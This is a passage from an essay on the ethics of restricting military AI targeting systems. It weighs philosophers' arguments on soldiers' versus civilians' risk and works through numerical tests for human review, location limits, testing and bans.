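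Kasher and Yadlin deny wanting "zero risk" for soldiers, since ground combat is always dangerous. They also want armies to reduce civilian harm in ways that endanger neither the troops nor the mission. Walzer answered that they still would not ask soldiers to take any additional risk for civilians. He seems to be right, because they write that the duty to limit civilian harm does not oblige a soldier to take more risk than the mission requires.

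Avishai Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, and Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, think armies should fight as carefully near the other side's noncombatants as they would near their own citizens, in a passage quoted in *Bombing civilians* (Rocker, 2009). They imagine that Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement, has captured the Israeli kibbutz of Manara. They argue that if soldiers should accept danger to spare civilians while retaking Manara, they should do so on any other battlefield, whatever the civilians' nationality.

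Kasher and Yadlin replied that Israel would be responsible for everyone in Manara because it controls the territory. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army does not need to attack a place it already controls. This is a convincing reply to the point about control, but Israel might still owe its own citizens in Manara a rescue that it does not owe to people in Gaza.

The political scientist Shlomo Avineri made a similar point, writing that no army can treat an enemy population as it treats its own. Margalit and Walzer agreed that a state need not protect foreigners from every danger, and their claim covers only the risks that its army imposes on them. A targeting system's mistakes are risks of this kind, so an army that uses such a system will find their argument hard to avoid.

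The two sides also disagreed about warnings. Kasher and Yadlin pointed to more than 150,000 warning calls that Israel had made to people in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people always stay, as they did in Vietnam, because they are ill, care for someone who is, or have nowhere to go. An army therefore has to find out whether civilians have left, which will probably endanger soldiers. AI could ease this conflict between protecting civilians and protecting soldiers by helping an army check a building from a distance, but only if the check was reliable.

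### What the ranking implies for AI

Kasher and Yadlin's ranking concerns civilians near a real terrorist, so it gives less support to error-prone AI than it first appears to. If software sends a missile to the wrong house, no terrorist is inside and the strike protects nobody. Kasher and Yadlin also require reliable, up-to-date evidence that a person is directly involved in terrorism, though the evidence can show that this is probable rather than certain. A target list with a high known error rate would fail that requirement.

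The historian Zeev Sternhell described such a mistake in a letter printed alongside Avineri's. In January 2009, Israeli tank shells killed three daughters and a niece of the Gaza doctor Ezzeldeen Abu al-Aish in his home. The Defence Ministry said that soldiers had seen figures they suspected of directing sniper fire, but it did not contradict the doctor's claim that there were no militants in the building. Sternhell blamed the wish to keep soldiers out of danger. No AI was involved, but an officer who strikes on an unchecked AI match takes the same kind of risk.

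An analyst who reviews a target list usually sits far from the fighting, so spending another hour on a name does not endanger him. The ranking matters only if the delay endangers someone else, such as soldiers under fire. Kasher and Yadlin could therefore accept slow review of planned strikes while opposing it for a weapon that must stop a missile within seconds.

They would also have to put the public first when an army uses its tools at home, because the residents of El Paso rank above the soldiers who might fire a laser over them. The English hospital patients whom WannaCry affected rank below the attacker's own soldiers, but Kasher and Yadlin's reason for excusing the attacker does not apply, because no terrorist was hiding among the patients.

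Other critics would narrow the ranking further. Jeff McMahan, in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, argues that soldiers' safety could take priority, if ever, only when they are fighting a just war. That condition makes the ranking hard to use as a general rule for military AI, since nearly every government thinks its own war is just. A later letter in The New York Review of Books pointed out that most Israeli soldiers are conscripts, whereas professional soldiers accept danger as part of the job. Kasher and Yadlin's argument is therefore weaker for the all-volunteer American military, though they deny that volunteering lets a state risk its soldiers' lives without good reason.

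They do have a strong objection to Walzer's rule that soldiers must accept "some risk" for civilians. Commanders cannot coordinate thousands of people if each decides what "some" means, and Walzer admits that philosophers cannot supply a number. With software, a commander can be more precise by setting a maximum error rate or requiring an hour's review of every planned strike, but he still has to justify the figure he chooses.

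### Killing someone who may be innocent

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Risky Killing* (2017) that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent. *Innocent* here means not liable to attack. People are *liable* if they have lost their right not to be killed, for example because they are responsible for a deadly threat that others can stop only by killing them.

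In one of Lazar's examples, a sniper is firing into a crowd and Allie, a demolition worker, sees a man on a building who seems to be aiming a rifle. After hearing a radio report and looking through a telescope, she is 99 per cent sure that he is the sniper. She blows up the building and then learns that he was holding a camera with a long lens. In a second version, she sees him only dimly and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he is the sniper, but she kills him anyway. Lazar thinks the second killing wrongs the man more because it shows less respect for his life and leaves his safety more dependent on luck, since Allie was ready to kill him even though she thought he probably wasn't the sniper.

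Lazar uses invented numbers to show how this could affect a decision. Killing an innocent person scores 100 points of badness if the killer is certain the victim is innocent, and the score falls steadily towards 50 as the killer becomes more confident that the victim is liable. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a target is innocent, the expected badness of killing him is 0.5 × 75, or 37.5. If there is a 90 per cent chance, it is 0.9 × 95, or 85.5. If every innocent death scored 100, the figures would be 50 and 90. An aim worth 40 points could therefore justify the first killing on Lazar's scale, but not on one where every innocent death scores 100. Under his principle, better evidence makes a killing easier to justify by more than the reduction in expected innocent deaths alone would.

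This makes review of a targeting system's output most valuable where errors are most common. In the imaginary search of a million adults, 64 per cent of the people the program flagged were not fighters, and a careful review cut this to 17 per cent. That reduces the share of wrong targets by 73 per cent and, on Lazar's scale, the expected badness per target by 81 per cent. He thinks the true scale probably rises more steeply as innocence becomes more likely, so the exact reduction would depend on its shape.

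Lazar measures the risk by what the killer sincerely believes, so on his principle an officer who wrongly thinks his software is almost perfect commits a less serious wrong than one who knows how often it fails. If nothing else mattered, an army could make its killings less wrong by never measuring its errors. But Lazar excludes self-deceived beliefs, and he allows that people may also act wrongly by failing to learn the odds, so an army that avoids testing because it fears the result has little excuse.

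Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, rejects a fixed threshold of certainty, like proof beyond reasonable doubt, and prefers to weigh probabilities against what is at stake. An error rate of 5 per cent might then be tolerable for a gun that stops missiles from sinking a ship, but not for a list of homes that analysts have a week to check. Lazar also thinks that an attacker with two ways to achieve the same aim must choose the one less likely to kill an innocent person. This is a strong reason to require a check whenever the burden of checking is small.

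Lazar (2015) uses this principle to argue that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, because a civilian is almost always more likely to be innocent. Victor Tadros, in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, thinks this is false and suggests a principle that covers only intentional killing by people with just aims. This narrower principle might still cover a man whom an officer kills because a program wrongly listed him as a fighter, but not the neighbours who die with him.

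### A test with numbers

Officials should restrict a use of military AI if the restriction would prevent more harm to people who are not liable to attack than it would cause to such people through delay or lost capability. Civilians count on both sides of this comparison, because AI errors can harm them and a slow defence may fail to protect them. The army's own troops also count on both sides, because they can die from AI errors or from delay.

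Suppose that an army uses a targeting system 10,000 times and it makes a serious error 5 per cent of the time. Human review cuts the error rate to 2 per cent, and 30 per cent of errors fall on outsiders, meaning civilians in this example. The number of such errors that review prevents is

10,000 × (0.05 − 0.02) × 0.30 = 90

If each of those errors would have killed one civilian, review is justified as long as the delay causes fewer than 90 deaths, or about one for every 111 uses. If the delay causes more, the army should look for a faster check or go without one.

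The result depends on the share of errors that harm outsiders and the relative weight given to a soldier's life. The last column assumes that delay kills only soldiers and that each soldier counts as much as three foreign civilians, a ratio chosen only for illustration.

| Share of errors falling on outsiders | Such errors prevented | Deaths from delay that cancel the benefit, all lives equal | Same, if a soldier counts as three civilians |
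|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| 10% | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 1% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the premise that failures harm only the enemy. If that were true, a single death from delay would be enough to reject the review. But when an army uses a system often, even a small share of failures that harm other people matters. If failures fall "mainly" on the enemy, and that means 90 per cent of them, there are still 30 prevented deaths to weigh against the delay.

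One severe error can kill more people than many ordinary ones combined. If one of the 90 errors struck a school and killed 157 people, as the missile in Minab did, review would prevent 246 deaths instead of 90. An army therefore needs to know both how common and how severe its system's errors are.

Kasher and Yadlin would probably not accept a fixed ratio for weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, but their ranking lowers the break-even point. Margalit and Walzer's distinction between imposing a risk and failing to protect someone could raise it, because in this example the army itself kills the civilians, while the enemy kills the soldiers. Someone who thinks killing a person is twice as bad as failing to save one would accept up to 180 deaths from delay.

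For a planned campaign, delay may do little harm. One hour of review for each of the 10,000 uses would take five analysts about a year, or 50 analysts about five weeks, and the army could hire them in advance. In air defence, however, if waiting for approval let through one missile in 100, and each of those missiles killed one person, the delay would cause 100 deaths over 10,000 uses and the review would no longer be justified. The usual arguments for speed are therefore good reasons to exempt some systems from review, but they don't apply equally to all systems.

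An army may not be the best judge of these figures. Sullivan points out that the harm from armed forces' errors often falls on other people. His example is Test in Ukraine, a programme that lets foreign companies try out weapons on the battlefield and learn from the results quickly, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer if the weapons fail. Ukrainians also have the most to gain if the weapons work, so the programme may still benefit them. But an army that suffers from delay and not from errors abroad has a reason to overestimate the harm from delay and underestimate the harm from errors, so somebody outside the chain of command should check its figures.

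### Tiny chances of enormous harm

A count of ordinary errors leaves out unlikely disasters, such as a nuclear war started by a false warning. Suppose that officials can either remove a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million people will die or save 100 people from certain death. The first option saves 800 lives on average, but most likely it will save nobody. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people even if a few others then certainly suffer the same harm. On this view, a restriction on AI in nuclear command could be justified despite its drawbacks, even if it probably never prevents a disaster.

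This reasoning lets anyone win an argument by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Nobody knows the probability that an AI error will start a nuclear war. For low or unknown probabilities, Kasher and Yadlin recommend choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but that does not help if the worst outcome of both options is a lost or widened war. It is more useful to ask how the disaster would happen and whether a restriction with few drawbacks would interrupt it. A rule that no automated warning can trigger a nuclear launch without confirmation from a separate source easily meets this test, because it interrupts a known sequence of errors. A ban on all military language models fails it, because the ban would also cover models that write award citations.

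### Rights that do not add up

Another objection is that people's rights cannot be added and subtracted. A family whose house is targeted by mistake has a complaint against the army even if the same policy saved a hundred soldiers. Many philosophers accept a limited form of this view, which Francis calls Partial Aggregation. It holds that enough somewhat smaller harms can outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. The test therefore weighs deaths from errors only against *comparable* harm, such as deaths and grave injuries from delay, and ignores saved staff hours, however many there are.

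Repeated small risks are harder to fit into this view. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar observes that we may accept a very small risk of death to spare enough people a headache. He asks whether we may keep making that choice if, after enough repetitions, someone will almost certainly die. In the example without review, each use of the system has a 1.5 per cent chance of harming an outsider. An officer who approves one strike may reasonably hope that nothing goes wrong, but the official who sets the policy for 10,000 uses should expect about 150 of them to harm outsiders, and has to justify those harms together.

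People accept a similar pattern with cars, which kill some pedestrians every year. Lazar's explanation is that everyone imposes small risks on everyone else and shares in the benefits. This doesn't hold for civilians near a foreign army's targets, who bear most of the risk and may gain nothing.

The objection also shows a limit of the test. Cutting the expected errors that harm outsiders from 150 to 60 can justify the review without justifying the remaining 60. Someone who takes rights seriously may conclude that the army should not use the system at all. They can still reason with numbers. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* argues that an ethics based on duties can use the basic tools of decision theory. Such an ethics can, for instance, give a killing more weight than a death that the army fails to prevent.

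### Rivals who do not hold back

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a March 2026 debate between two teams of Harvard students over whether the American AI strategy was good enough. The team defending the strategy argued that the most dangerous risk is falling behind a rival in technology, and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. If that team is right, a restriction that binds only one side could be far worse than the deaths from any single delay.

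The test can also count deaths that a restriction would cause by making defeat more likely. If defeat in a war would cause 100,000 additional deaths, a restriction that raised the chance of defeat by only 0.09 percentage points would cause 90 deaths on average, enough to cancel the benefit of human review in the example. People who worry about accidental nuclear war cannot dismiss this as speculation, because they also multiply a small probability by a huge loss. But if the same restriction also lowered by 0.009 percentage points the chance of an accidental war that would kill a million people, it would prevent 90 deaths on average, offsetting those from the higher chance of defeat.

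Anyone raising this objection therefore needs evidence that a particular restriction makes defeat more likely. The opposing team in the Belfer Center debate said that speed and innovation do not produce security by themselves. A classifier that is unreliable at finding tanks remains so however reckless a rival is, and a test that exposes its faults may make the army stronger. Separating military data from a civilian model need not slow anyone on the battlefield. The objection is most convincing for restrictions that take away a working capability, such as a ban on drones that can finish an attack after the enemy has jammed their radio link.

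Even there, a rival's conduct affects only how much a government would lose by restricting the system. It does not make foreign civilians liable to attack, and they have usually had no say in what either government builds. A government could agree to review the restriction if a rival fields a weapon that the restricted system is needed to stop. This would be safer than abandoning the restriction on the assumption that the rival will field one.

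### Restrictions that lead to worse tools

An army that bans AI will still make errors. Suppose the army in the example gives the same 10,000 decisions to tired analysts who err 8 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of their errors also harm outsiders, the expected number of outsiders harmed rises from 150 to 240. If the analysts erred only 1 per cent of the time, that number would fall to 30 and the ban would look much better.

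Soldiers and governments may also get around a restriction. A soldier who finds the approved model too slow might paste a report into a public chatbot, and a government that dislikes one supplier's limits can buy from another, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms. Officials should therefore judge a restriction by what people will actually do under it. If the likely substitute is worse, that is a reason to restrict the substitute too, or to choose a milder rule that people will follow. Restricting some tools can still make sense, since some dangerous uses have no easy substitute.

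### Matching the restriction to the danger

Each kind of restriction works against some routes of harm and does little about others.

| Restriction | What it can reduce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Misidentification and other faults that testers can reproduce | Hidden triggers and new enemy tricks |
| Human approval | Misidentification, and escalation through automatic fire | Errors that the reviewer has no time or information to catch |
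| Separation of models | Faults that pass from a military model to a civilian one | Strikes on the wrong people |
| Limit on place of use | Harm to bystanders and misuse at home | Code that spreads by itself |
| Ban | Every harm from the banned use | Harm from whatever replaces it |

Testing is the strongest candidate for a general requirement. Without it, nobody knows a system's error rate well enough to judge whether a stricter rule's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. The army can also do most of the testing before it urgently needs the system.

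Human approval suits planned strikes, where reviewers can have time and their own information. For weapons that must fire within seconds, restricting where they can be used may protect civilians better. Suppose the army in the example allowed its system only in places such as open sea or empty desert, where 3 per cent of errors would affect outsiders. Even without human approval, the expected number of errors affecting outsiders in 10,000 uses would fall from 150 to 15, a larger reduction than it achieved. But the army could not use the system in a city, where it may need it most. Restrictions on location also suit counter-drone lasers and surveillance tools at home, where an outside agency can decide whether the area is safe or the purpose lawful.

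Separating models is worthwhile for systems whose data or changes might return to public use, but no one should adopt it to make strikes more accurate. A limit on where hacking agents operate has to be a technical barrier that blocks networks outside the mission. None of these measures would have contained EternalBlue once thieves had it, but a duty to report the Windows flaw to Microsoft sooner could have protected the hospitals.

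A ban needs the strongest justification, because it prevents the benefits of a use along with its harms. It makes most sense if errors would be catastrophic or impossible to correct, if no milder rule would reduce them enough, and if the army has a safer way to do the same job. Letting a language model launch nuclear weapons on its own meets all three conditions, while letting one summarise maintenance records meets none.
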